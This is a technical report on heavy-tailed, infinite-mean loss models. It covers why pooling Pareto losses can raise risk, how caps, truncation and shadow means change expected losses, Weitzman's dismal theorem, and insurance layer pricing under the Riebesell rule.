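Pooling can leave every firm worse off even though it creates no new losses. In any one year, the pool only divides a fixed total differently. Most members pay more than they would have alone, and the few with the largest losses pay far less. If the mean is finite, the savings in those few cases balance the extra payments on average. An average of identically distributed losses then has the same mean as a single loss, and so the same area under the curve P(X > x). If the average's curve is higher at some levels, it must be lower at others. When the mean is infinite, both areas are infinite, and the average's curve can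 be higher at every level.

Chen and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. If the mean is finite, the weighted average of the losses can dominate a single loss only if all the losses are always equal, however they depend on one another. Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, adds that spreading exposure over independent losses always raises the chance of exceeding sufficiently low levels, as the Pareto(2) figures at a level of 2 illustrate. Infinite-mean Pareto losses are special because the increase continues at all higher levels.

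### Capital for a pool of losses

The pooled loss is more likely to exceed any given level, so its VaR is higher at every probability. Equivalently, the VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs, a property called superadditivity. Two Pareto(0.5) losses each have a 99% VaR of 10,000, but their total has a 99% VaR of about 40,000. For Pareto(1), the figures are 100 each and about 205 together. A bank with such losses would hold too little capital if it treated the sum of its business lines' VaRs as a cautious estimate. Earlier results established superadditivity only for probabilities close to 100%.

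Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, looked for the effect in records of 1,274 marine insurance losses and 10,915 wildfire suppression costs from Alberta. They rescaled the marine losses to be similar in size to the wildfire costs, treated the two kinds of loss as independent, and calculated quantiles from the data without fitting a curve. The VaR of the combined loss was higher than the sum of the two VaRs up to a probability of about 98.5%. Close to 100% it could not be higher, because each data set has a largest loss and the combined loss cannot exceed the sum of those two.

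Some superadditivity at low probabilities is normal, so the figure of 98.5% needs a benchmark. The effect ends at about 85% for two Pareto(2) losses and at about 97.6% for two Pareto(1.1) losses, and both distributions have finite means. The data therefore point to a very heavy tail but do not show that the mean is infinite. The distinction may not matter to a firm that sets its capital at the 95% level, because pooling raises the capital required there in either case.

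### Spreading a budget over infinite-mean gains

The same inequality means that pooling improves gains. Suppose an investor divides a fixed budget among projects that each pay an independent Pareto(α) amount per dollar invested, with α at most 1. In their paper on diversification without risk aversion, Chen and colleagues show that a more even division gives a higher chance of exceeding any given level of profit. An equal split is therefore best for anyone who prefers more money to less.

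With finite-mean gains, the best choice depends on what the investor wants. Suppose an investor can choose between one or two projects with Pareto(2) payoffs. An investor who needs a tenfold return to avoid bankruptcy should put everything into one project, because the chance of success is 1% with one and 0.62% with two, as the table shows. An investor who only needs to double the money should use both, because that raises the chance from 25% to 28%. If the payoffs are Pareto(1), whose mean is infinite, both investors should spread their money. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an expected-utility agent must be risk-averse to favour spreading over every set of independent, identically distributed finite-mean prospects, but only needs to prefer more to less to favour spreading over infinite-mean Pareto gains.

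They suggest this could explain why venture capital firms, which are not obviously risk-averse, invest in many start-ups. That is plausible, since some studies have found infinite-mean returns from technological innovation. But the model assumes that a project's payoff is proportional to the amount invested. If a start-up fails unless it raises some minimum sum, a fund that divides its money among too many start-ups could lose all of it.

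### Partial pooling and rare accidents

The original theorem compares holding one loss with holding several. Chen and colleagues extended it to compare portfolios that each hold several losses. If two portfolios of independent Pareto(α) losses have the same total exposure, the one with more even holdings is more likely to exceed any given level above that total. Equal shares in three losses are therefore worse than equal shares in two, and a firm that must pool does better in a smaller pool.

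The extension also covers losses with different tail indices, provided that evening out the holdings moves exposure towards the heavier tails. When it moves exposure towards the lighter tails, the more even spread makes large losses more likely, while the lighter tails make them less likely. In a simulation with tail indices of 0.15 and 0.75, neither portfolio appeared to dominate the other.

If losses follow a Pareto curve only above some level c, the more evenly spread portfolio's total loss is still more likely to exceed any given level beyond c times the total exposure. Spreading exposure more evenly also makes large losses more likely for an insurer that pays only the part of each loss above a deductible.

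Most firms have no serious accident in most years, so a realistic model needs a triggering event as well as a loss size. Pooling still carries a penalty in this model, however the events depend on one another, as long as they are independent of the sizes of the losses. But the penalty can be very small. Suppose two firms each have an independent 1% chance of an accident with a Pareto(1) cost, and share the costs equally. A firm's chance of paying anything rises from 1% to 1.99%, but its chance of paying more than 10 rises only from 0.1% to 0.10015%. Even a slight practical benefit of sharing, such as joint safety inspections, could outweigh that. With Pareto(0.5) costs, the chance of paying more than 10 rises from 0.32% to 0.45%, which is harder to offset.

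### When an infinite mean is not enough

The St. Petersburg lottery closely resembles Pareto(1), but the theorem does not fully apply to it. Chen and colleagues compare one ticket with a one-third share in each of three tickets. The single ticket pays at least 8 dollars with probability 25%, while the three shares together do so with probability 61/256, or about 23.8%. Spreading the stake over three tickets therefore does not improve the chance of reaching every payout level, although both options have infinite expected value. Half shares in two tickets, or quarter shares in four, do dominate a single ticket, meaning they are at least as likely to reach any given payout.

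Vincent's work explains the difference. The main condition in it is that taking a fraction θ of a prospect X should not reduce the chance of exceeding any level by more than that fraction:

P(θX > x) ≥ θ · P(X > x), for every x of at least 0.

A third of a ticket pays 8 dollars or more only if the whole ticket pays at least 24. Prizes are powers of 2, so the ticket must pay at least 32, which has a probability of 1/16. That is less than a third of the 25% chance that a whole ticket pays 8 dollars or more, so the condition fails for a third. It holds for a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For independent losses, identical or not, Vincent proves that if the condition holds for every relevant combination of shares, pooling is worse than bearing in full one loss picked at random with probabilities equal to the shares.

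Some infinite-mean losses never satisfy the condition. Vincent gives as an example a loss that exceeds x with probability 1/(x ln x) for every x from e (about 2.72) upwards. Its mean is infinite, but its tail falls slightly faster than that of Pareto(1). Averaging two such losses lowers the chance of exceeding 1,000 by about 9%, so pooling helps at that level.

In 2024, Müller proved the comparison between one loss and a weighted average for a wider class of distributions, built from the Cauchy distribution. Arab and colleagues, and Chen and Shneer, proved it for other wider classes. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that build up over time through random jumps. They find that pooling is worse over every length of time if and only if there are no downward jumps and g(x + y) is never more than g(x) + g(y), where g(x) is the rate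 at which jumps larger than 1/x occur.

Under that condition, halving the size threshold can at most double the number of jumps above it. Pareto jumps with α of at most 1 meet this requirement, but Pareto(2) jumps can become four times as frequent. Liu and Mao also show that two losses can have the same tail at very high levels but differ in whether the penalty holds everywhere. In one of their examples, the penalty is absent over a short period and appears over longer ones. An analyst who has estimated α at 0.8 can therefore expect pooling to be harmful at very high levels, but would need to know the rest of the distribution to say the same about moderate losses.

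### Losses with a common cause

Pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses is harmful when the losses are independent, although insurers usually worry more about losses that strike together. If one event causes identical losses for every firm, the average loss equals each firm's own loss, so pooling changes nothing. Chen and colleagues show that pooling is also harmful under a form of negative dependence, in which a small loss for one firm makes small losses for the others less likely. Such losses would be ideal for pooling if their means were finite.

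When losses are neither independent nor identical, the effect of pooling depends on how they are linked. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, study losses of the form X = R · Y, where R is a factor that affects every firm, such as the severity of a natural disaster, and Y is specific to the firm. They prove that pooling worsens losses for every possible set of firm-specific factors if and only if R belongs to a class that includes the infinite-mean Pareto distributions.

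The reason is easiest to see when R is Pareto(1). A firm with factor Y loses more than s with probability Y/s, or with certainty if Y is larger than s. This probability rises in proportion to Y until it reaches 1. Suppose Y is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A firm on its own loses more than 2 with probability 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, so 75% overall. If two firms with independent factors share their losses equally, their average factor is 1 a quarter of the time and at least 2 otherwise, so the chance that each loses more than 2 rises to 87.5%. For losses above 3, sharing does not change the probability. Pooling evens out the firm-specific factors, but it cannot reduce R, which makes the mean infinite.

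Miao and colleagues note that the penalty can be absent under some weaker definitions of positive dependence, so a firm cannot infer a penalty just because losses tend to rise together.

A more tailored way to divide the total is conditional mean risk sharing. Once the total loss is known, each firm pays the expected value of its own loss given that total. This payment is always finite, even if the firm's original loss has an infinite mean, because no firm's loss can exceed the total. When the losses have finite means, each firm's payment is less variable than its own loss. But if the common factor R belongs to the same class as before, each firm's payment stochastically dominates its original loss, so matching payments to the risk each firm brings does not remove the penalty.

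### A market in which nobody shares

Firms could trade losses at market prices instead of joining a pool on fixed terms, and they might reach a better arrangement that way. In their paper on risk exchange, Chen and colleagues model a market in which every firm starts with one infinite-mean loss. A firm can pass any part of its loss to others and take on parts of theirs, for a premium proportional to the amount transferred. Each firm minimizes its own measure of risk plus any cost of changing its total exposure. The market is in equilibrium when every part of every loss has a holder and no firm wants to change its holdings at current prices.

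In any such equilibrium, all the losses have the same premium per unit and each firm holds exactly one loss, though firms may swap whole losses. For example, if every firm uses the 99% VaR, the losses are Pareto(1) and changing exposure costs nothing, the premium is 100 per unit. This equals the VaR of each unit of loss a firm gives up, so no firm gains by trading. By contrast, when losses are independent with a finite mean and firms use Expected Shortfall, there is an equilibrium in which every firm holds a share of every loss, in proportion to its initial exposure.

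Outside investors with no losses of their own can change the result if they tolerate risk better than the firms do. Suppose the firms use the 99% VaR, which is 100 for Pareto(1), and the investors use the 95% VaR, which is 20. Both sides have the same quadratic cost of changing their exposure, high enough that firms pass on only part of their losses. With one investor per firm, the premium is 60 per unit, and both sides gain. With three investors per firm, the premium falls to 40, and firms transfer more. Each investor still takes a slice of only one loss. Dividing a single loss among many holders reduces what each can lose, and the penalty arises only when a holder replaces part of one loss with part of another.

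Chen and Wang cite models by Ibragimov and colleagues in which insurers facing catastrophic losses may decline to share risks or stay out of the market. Actual reinsurers do hold many catastrophe risks at once, but their contracts normally limit the losses they take on, and the theorem does not apply to bounded losses at every level.

### How far the advice against pooling goes

Expected utility theory gives a risk-averse firm no reason to keep its own infinite-mean loss rather than pool it. A firm that is risk-averse in the standard sense assigns both options an expected utility of minus infinity.

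Stochastic dominance favours the single loss. Chen and colleagues note that this ranking requires only that the agent cares solely about the probabilities of different losses and never prefers a loss that is at least as large in every case. Both assumptions are hard to reject, so the tie is better understood as a failure of expected utility to rank the options than as a reason for indifference.

Whether pooling makes infinite-mean losses riskier depends on the definition of risk. Economists usually call one prospect riskier than another with the same mean if it is more spread out. The formal version, the convex order, compares the expected values of all functions that bend upwards. Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, extend it to infinite means and find that the pooled loss still counts as less spread out, as it does when the mean is finite.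 By this standard, pooling reduces risk even though it makes every large loss more likely.

The two results are compatible because, when positive losses have an infinite mean, a loss counts as more spread out if it has a better chance of being small. Any upward-bending function that increases anywhere has an infinite expected value for such losses, so it cannot distinguish between them. Only decreasing functions can, and they give the most weight to small losses. For example, a firm with its own Pareto(1) loss has a 50% chance of losing less than 2, while a firm with half shares in two such losses has a 36% chance. Côté and Wang accept that the convex order may not capture what most people mean by risk in this setting. Stochastic dominance is the better guide here, because a loss far below an infinite mean is no disadvantage to whoever has to pay it.

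The theorem also compares portfolios with the same total exposure, so it gives no reason to prefer a whole loss to half of one, or to consider a larger exposure safe because it is concentrated. With a Pareto(1) loss, halving the exposure cuts the chance of losing more than 10 from 10% to 5%. A firm that can reduce its exposure at a reasonable price should usually do so, whether or not it pools what remains.

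Equal exposure can be hard to judge in practice. Suppose the firm choosing a site for its plant could instead build two independent plants of half the size, where any accident would cost half as much. If each small plant were as likely to have an accident as the large one, the theorem would favour the large plant. But a smaller plant might also have fewer accidents. If the large plant has a 1% chance of an accident with a Pareto(1) cost in millions, its chance of losing more than 10 million is 0.1%. If each small plant has a 0.5% chance of an accident, the chance that the two together lose more than 10 million is about 0.05%. The firm therefore needs to know how accident frequency changes with plant size before it can use the theorem to choose between them.

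## What cutting off the tail of a model does to the answer

Infinite means and the penalty for pooling both come from models in which a loss can be of any size. Since money, people and time are finite, the obvious remedy is to add an upper bound to the model. Chen and Wang agree that analysts can do this, or can replace the extreme tail with a lighter one, but warn that the results may vary or even mislead. (The agents in this section are firms, analysts and, in the climate example, a whole society. All outcomes are losses.)

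### Truncating and capping

An analyst can impose a bound u on losses in two ways. Truncation gives losses above u zero probability and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A cap leaves the probabilities unchanged but counts any loss above u as u. A cap suits a firm that can lose no more than its capital, because larger accidents can still happen and would take all of it. Truncation suits a geological fault that cannot store enough energy for an earthquake above a certain size.

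Actuaries call the mean of a capped loss its limited expected value. It is the area under the curve P(X > x) up to the cap, so for a Pareto loss

E[min(X, u)] = 1 + ∫₁^u x^(−α) dx,

which is 1 + ln u when α = 1 and 1 + (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) for any other α.

| Cap u | Pareto(1.1) | Pareto(1) | Pareto(0.9) | Pareto(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 11 | 62 |
| 1 million | 8.5 | 14.8 | 31 | 1,999 |
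| 1 billion | 9.7 | 21.7 | 70 | 63,245 |
| No cap | 11 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Every capped mean is finite, but at α = 0.5 the cap largely determines it. Raising the cap a thousandfold makes the mean about 32 times as large. At α = 1, the same change adds only 6.9 to the mean. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 has a bigger effect, doubling the mean when the cap is 1 million. An analyst whose estimate of α is close to 1 should therefore worry about that estimate at least as much as about the cap. The capped mean changes smoothly as α passes 1. With a cap of 1,000, Pareto(1.1) and Pareto(1) have similar means, even though only the first has a finite mean without the cap.

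Truncation gives lower means than capping. At α = 0.5 the truncated mean is exactly √u, so a bound of 1 million gives a mean of 1,000, compared with 1,999 under capping. The difference comes from the one loss in a thousand that reaches the cap and counts as a million, which adds 1,000 to the capped mean. When the cap is high and α is below 1, such losses contribute a fraction of about 1 − α of the capped mean, so the choice between the two methods matters more for heavier tails. At α = 1 and a bound of 1 million, the truncated mean is 13.8 and the capped mean is 14.8.

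Authors do not always use these terms in the same way. In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) use "truncation" for what this report calls a cap, and mention a more common version that counts any outcome beyond the bound as zero.

### When the bound decides the choice

If losses are capped, the expected losses at a firm's two possible plant sites are finite and no longer tie. If no accident can cost more than 1 trillion, the expected cost is 14.8 million at the northern site and about 2 billion at the southern one. The northern site has the lower expected cost under any cap, because an accident there is less likely to exceed any given loss.

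The smaller southern plant, where every accident costs a tenth as much, is a harder case because neither plant's losses dominate the other's. With a cap of 10 million, the expected cost is 1.9 million for the small southern plant and 3.3 million for the northern one. With a cap of 1 billion, the expected costs are 19.9 million and 7.9 million. The ranking changes at a cap of about 72 million, so a cap chosen only to get a finite answer may also determine which site the firm picks.

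A firm can't quickly learn the right bound from experience. With a cap, the law of large numbers applies again and the average loss converges, but this can take a very long time. For a Pareto(0.5) loss capped at 1 million, half the mean comes from the largest 0.1% of losses, and a firm that has recorded a hundred losses has a 90% chance of having seen none that large. It would need about 33,000 losses to reduce the standard error of the average to 10% of the mean. With a cap of 1 billion, it would need about a million.

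### Pooling losses that have an upper limit

Pooling capped losses can still raise the chance of exceeding a wide range of loss levels, though not all levels, because capped losses have a finite mean. Suppose n firms share n independent Pareto losses equally, with α at most 1 and each loss capped at c. If any loss reaches the cap, every firm's share is at least c/n. A share therefore exceeds any level below c/n in the same cases as it would without the cap, and the diversification penalty at those levels is unchanged. With ten firms and a cap of 1 million, pooling raises the chance of exceeding any level between 1 and 100,000.

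Chen and colleagues prove a version for unequal shares. They compare two portfolios of capped Pareto losses with the same total exposure, one more evenly spread than the other. The more even portfolio is at least as likely to exceed any loss level between the total exposure and an upper limit of the cap multiplied by the smallest holding in the less even portfolio.

Above c/n, the effect of pooling can reverse abruptly. For two Pareto(1) losses capped at 1,000, c/n is 500. Pooling them raises each firm's chance of losing more than 500 from 0.200% to 0.201%, but cuts its chance of losing more than 510 from 0.196% to 0.011%. A single capped loss adds at most 500 to each firm's share, so a share above 510 requires the other loss to exceed 20. With Pareto(0.5) losses, pooling raises the chance of losing more than 500 from 4.5% to 6.3% and lowers the chance of losing more than 510 from 4.4% to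 1.4%. A firm that would fail after losing 400 is safer on its own, while one that could survive a loss of 510 is safer in the pool.

The number of firms matters as much as the cap. If Pareto(1) losses are capped at 1 million, pooling raises each firm's chance of losing more than 100 whenever the pool has fewer than 10,000 firms. In a pool of a million firms, each would pay about 15, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and would almost never pay more than 100. Insurance then works as usual, though a firm on its own would lose more than 15 only about 7% of the time.

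Ibragimov and Walden established a similar result for symmetric stable distributions, which have Pareto-like tails for both gains and losses. They start from G, the amount by which combining two uncapped risks raises the chance of exceeding some disaster level. A cap can reduce the pool's loss only if at least one of the n risks exceeds the cap. The pool therefore remains worse than a single risk whenever G is greater than (n − 1) times the chance that one risk exceeds the cap. Raising the cap reduces that chance, so with a high enough cap, pooling is always worse at the chosen disaster level.

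Ibragimov and Walden's numerical estimates make the result look less useful than it is. For α = 0.85 and a level that one risk exceeds 1% of the time, a cap of about 2,700 times that level is enough for two risks, and about 24,700 times for 35. For pure Pareto losses, the argument above requires a cap of only twice the level for two losses and 35 times for 35. Part of the gap arises because a gain on one symmetric risk can offset a capped loss on another. They also used rough inequalities, and note that much lower caps may be enough.

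An agent who is risk-averse at every level of loss should pool bounded risks, however high the bound, because pooling makes the largest losses less likely. The advice can change if the agent stops being risk-averse beyond some large loss, for instance because limited liability leaves others to bear the rest.

### The shadow mean

Both truncation and capping treat the bound as a sharp edge. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother method. Let Y be a loss between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. They transform it into

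Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

When Y is small compared with H, Z is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. An analyst can therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the large values of Z, even one with an infinite mean, and then reverse the transformation:

Y = H − (H − L) · e^(−(Z − L)/H).

This Y can never exceed H, so its mean is finite. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

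If Z is Pareto(0.5) and the upper limit is 1 million, the shadow mean is about 1,770, while truncation gives 1,000 and a cap gives 1,999. At α = 1, the shadow mean is 14.2, while truncation gives 13.8 and a cap gives 14.8. For an exact Pareto tail, hard truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's shadow mean method, although they state that it gives a higher one, particularly when α is below 1.

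Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They set the upper limit at the world population, 7.7 billion. The transformation changes the largest death toll on record, around 150 million, by only about 1%. Above a threshold of 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, which means an α of about 0.62.

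The shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, the method raised the average from 4.9 million to 7 million. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the sample average understates the risk. An upward correction is plausible, since a few dozen large epidemics are unlikely to include the worst ones possible, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so an approximate 95% interval for α runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Values above 1 would give a finite mean even without an upper bound on deaths.

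The shape of the transformation also affects the answer. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, points out that many other formulas would leave the observed death tolls almost unchanged and still keep the total below the world population. Corral kept α at 0.617 and calculated the mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths under several assumptions:

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths |
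|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 25.7 million |
| Truncation at the world population | 17.9 million |
| Exponential decline on the scale of the world population | 16.0 million |
| Exponential decline on a tenth of that scale | 6.5 million |
| Exponential decline on a hundredth of that scale | 2.6 million |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the data, because the decline would start at about 80 million deaths, but the worst epidemic killed well over 100 million. The other figures still differ by a factor of four.

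Corral also calls the transformation unphysical because it concentrates probability just below the upper limit. With α at 0.617, the transformation implies that an epidemic that killed half of humanity would have about a 31% chance of killing more than 99%. A simple cap would be worse, giving such an epidemic a 65% chance of killing everyone. Caps make sense for a firm's capital, which a big enough loss wipes out, but an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect.

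Statistical physicists normally assume that the size of a system limits how large the events within it can be, and they use theory or simulation to find where the tail starts to thin. Corral recommends this approach but notes that nobody knows the relevant scale for epidemics. Since the cut-off probably lies beyond every observed death toll, Corral considers it pointless to calculate the mean and advises using other measures of risk. That conclusion is too strong, because a planner choosing between a cheap and a very expensive precaution could still use a range of 6.5 to 25.7 million if every value in it led to the same choice.

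### The dismal theorem

The best-known dispute about such bounds comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*) asked how much a society should pay to protect its future when it cannot tell how bad the worst outcomes might be. Drawing on 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. These were admittedly crude guesses, but the theorem does not depend on them.

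In the model, people consume 1 unit today and an uncertain amount C in the future, after climate damage. The less they have, the more an extra unit is worth to them. Weitzman measures that worth as C^(−η), where η is their degree of risk aversion, and suggests 2 as a plausible value for η. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1% of today's level. The expected value of C^(−η), discounted for time, is the amount of consumption that society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future, and this amount diverges.

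If ln C follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But society has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Once the model allows for that uncertainty, ln C follows a Student-t distribution, whose tails decline as a power, like those of a Pareto distribution. Each further tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable, while the probability of falling that far declines by a smaller and smaller proportion. The expected value is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations. As with the ratio 1/U, the problem comes from dividing by a quantity that can be close to zero. The heavy tail alone does not cause it, because the mean of ln C can still be finite.

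To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor D below which consumption cannot fall, the equivalent of starvation or death. The floor depends on a parameter λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its destruction. When η is 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). Estimates of the value of a human life suggest a λ of about 100, and Weitzman expects the figure for a civilization to be much higher. Under the dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, however much data society has.

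Weitzman calculates that if λ is 1,000, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. For η = 2, this share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of catastrophe.

| λ | Consumption floor | Value of an extra unit at the floor | Share of consumption to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 83% |
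| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 million | 98% |

The floor makes each answer finite, but the policy ranges from a very large sacrifice to an almost total one depending on λ, and nobody knows which λ is right. Weitzman anticipated the objection that infinities have no place in economics. He replied that arbitrary bounds only replace the infinity with a large number that depends on the bounds chosen.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explained that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and society's risk aversion, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied where they hold. Weitzman had already conceded that the answer is finite if society's initial beliefs give very little weight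 to large standard deviations, though it then depends on those beliefs.

Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in 2011 he wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. In the same 2011 symposium, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to have unlimited value. Once that value has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Similarly, in the firm's choice of site, the small southern plant has the heavier tail but the lower expected cost with a cap of 10 million.

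The critics are right that a heavy tail does not by itself justify an almost unlimited sacrifice. But their objections do not refute Weitzman's more modest claim, because a ceiling on the value of consumption affects the result just as the floor does. Anyone who uses the model to set climate policy has to defend a particular ceiling or floor, since knowing that some limit must exist does not help to choose one.

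### What makes a bound defensible

The best justification for a bound is a limit that exists independently of the model. Taleb and Cirillo's examples include the principal of a loan and the energy available to an earthquake. The limit has to apply to the whole loss. They point out that a reinsurer may cap its payment on each contract but hold many contracts that depend on the same source of risk, so its total loss can far exceed any one cap.

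Even a real limit may be too high to give a useful estimate. If the only limit on the cost of an accident is 100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, the expected cost at the southern site is 20 billion, although half of all accidents there cost less than 4 million. That calculation assumes that the Pareto curve continues to the limit. If the tail thins out earlier, as Corral considers likely for epidemics, the true mean is lower, so a high limit gives only an upper bound on the expected loss, provided that the estimate of α is right.

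When the limit is uncertain, the analyst can calculate the expected loss for a range of caps and check whether the decision changes. Suppose the firm could prevent any accident at a site by spending 500 million, and wants to minimize its expected cost. At the northern site, the expected cost of an accident stays below 22 million for every cap up to 1,000 trillion, so the safeguard is not worth buying. At the southern site, it is worth buying only if the cap is above about 63 billion. The firm can therefore decide about the northern site without agreeing on a cap, and for the southern site it needs to know only whether the cap is above that figure. The firm should also vary α, because an error in α can matter more than an error in the cap.

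Some bounds have neither justification. Weitzman notes that one IPCC comparison of climate studies adjusted every distribution to give zero probability to a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 10°C. This lowered the estimates of extreme warming on which Weitzman's own figures partly rely. For one study with no effective upper limit, Weitzman replaced an infinite estimate with 8.2°C from the adjusted version.

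A bound can also enter a model without anyone choosing it. Suppose an AI agent simulates accidents at the southern site by drawing a random number U and calculating 1/U². If the software draws U from the multiples of 2^(−32) up to 1, the simulated cost has a finite mean of about 7 billion, in units of a million. If it uses multiples of 2^(−53), the mean for the same plant is about two million times as large.

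## Capped contracts and who bears the loss above the cap

Most insurance policies have a limit, an amount beyond which the insurer stops paying. A limit makes the insurer's expected payment finite even when the expected loss is infinite, just as a cap in a model does. But an analyst who caps a loss in a model can ignore the part above the cap, whereas someone has to bear the part of a real loss above a policy limit. If a firm insures a Pareto(0.5) loss up to 1 million, its uninsured loss still has an infinite mean. The loss has a 0.1% chance of passing the limit, and in half of those cases the firm has to find more than 3 million itself. (The agents here are insurers, the firms they insure and the members of mutual pools. All outcomes are losses.)

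### Limits, deductibles and layers

A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A policy with both a deductible a and a limit b covers a layer. The insurer pays nothing on a loss below a, the excess over a on a loss between a and b, and b − a on anything larger. Its expected payment is the difference between two limited expected values,

E[min(X, b)] − E[min(X, a)],

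which is the area under the curve P(X > x) between a and b. For a Pareto loss this is ln(b/a) when α = 1 and (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α))/(1 − α) for any other α, as long as a is at least 1.

| Layer | Pareto(2) | Pareto(1) | Pareto(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 62 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,937 |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 61,246 |
| Above 1 billion | almost 0 | infinite | infinite |

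At α = 1, every tenfold layer adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the insurer's expected payment, however high the layer starts. At α = 0.5, each layer adds more than all the layers below it combined. A deductible therefore saves an insurer little when losses are very heavy-tailed. With a policy limit of 1 million, a deductible of 1,000 cuts the expected payment by about half at α = 1, but by only 3% at α = 0.5.

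These figures are expected payments per loss. To set a premium, the insurer multiplies them by the expected number of losses and adds a charge for expenses and risk. The charge for risk normally makes high layers more expensive than their expected payments alone would. At α = 1 the second and third layers have the same expected payment, but the standard deviation of the payment is about 1,400 for the second and 44,500 for the third.

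A limit also makes errors in α less damaging. Fackler's *Reinventing Pareto* gives a formula for the ratio between the expected costs of two layers, which depends only on α and the layers' boundaries. Suppose an insurer knows from experience that the layer from 1 million to 10 million costs 100,000 a year. The expected annual cost of the next layer, from 10 million to 100 million, is then 63,000 if α is 1.2 and 158,000 if α is 0.8. That is a wide range, but the insurer can work with it. Without the upper limit, the expected cost would be 171,000 if α is 1.2 and infinite if α is 0.8.

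### The Riebesell rule

Liability insurers have long used a pricing rule that implies an infinite mean. In 1936 the German actuary Paul Riebesell proposed that doubling a policy's limit should always raise its premium, before expenses and profit, by the same percentage. *Exposure Rating in Liability Reinsurance* (Fackler and Mack, 2003) reports that German insurers and reinsurers apply this rule. It also shows that the rule is consistent with the standard model of insurance claims only above some threshold, and only if claims above that threshold follow a Pareto distribution.

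The tail index follows from the percentage. If doubling the limit u always raises the expected payment by a proportion z, the limited expected value must be proportional to u^s, where s = log₂(1 + z). The chance that a loss exceeds u is the rate at which the limited expected value grows with u, so it is proportional to u^(s−1). This is a Pareto tail with

α = 1 − log₂(1 + z).

A surcharge of 20%, which Fackler describes as typical, gives an α of about 0.74. Surcharges range from a few percent for personal liability to 40% or more for some professions. A 5% surcharge gives an α of 0.93, and a 40% surcharge gives 0.51.

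If the first million of cover costs 100 under the 20% rule, the layer from 1 million to 2 million costs 20, the layer from 2 million to 4 million costs 24, and the layer from 4 million to 8 million costs 28.8. Each doubling adds more to the premium than the one before, so unlimited cover would have an infinite price. Insurers rarely have to quote it, because almost all liability policies have a limit. Raising the limit from 1 million to 1 billion multiplies the premium by only about 6.2. Fackler adds that losses might follow the Pareto curve up to some level higher than any limit on sale and fall off faster beyond it. The tariff would then be accurate for every policy an insurer sells, even though the true mean was finite.

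The rule's success is therefore weak evidence that liability losses have an infinite mean. An actuary who uses the rule will always reach that conclusion, because every surcharge between 0% and 100% gives an α between 0 and 1. Li and Chi, in *Increased Limit Factors*, consider the rule suitable for some very heavy-tailed risks, such as product liability in the United States, but too heavy-tailed for general liability insurance in China, where each doubling of the limit tends to raise the expected payment by a smaller percentage than the last. They propose a modified rule with a second parameter, k, under which the expected payment at M times the basic limit is r^((log₂ M)^k) times the expected payment at the basic limit. Riebesell's rule is the case k = 1. For a simulated portfolio of Chinese losses, they set r at 1.157 and estimated k at 0.238.

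The modified rule still implies an infinite mean, because the factor keeps growing as M rises. But it grows so slowly that a limit a million times the basic one would cost only about 35% more, compared with about 18 times as much under the original rule. An insurer choosing between the two rules needs to know how quickly larger losses become less likely over the range of limits it sells, but not whether the mean is infinite, since that doesn't affect its prices.

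Riebesell's rule also fails for small limits. The expected payment under a limit cannot exceed the limit itself, so with a 20% surcharge, at most 26% of losses can exceed the threshold where the rule begins to apply. The threshold therefore has to be fairly high, and Fackler warns against using the rule to calculate the discount for a deductible of 200 euros.

The rule depends only on the ratio between limits, so insurers need not adjust it for inflation, which Fackler and Mack count as an advantage. Policyholders still need to adjust their limits. If every loss grows by 10% and the limit stays the same, the insurer's expected payment rises by only about 7% under the 20% rule, and the policyholder bears the rest of the increase.

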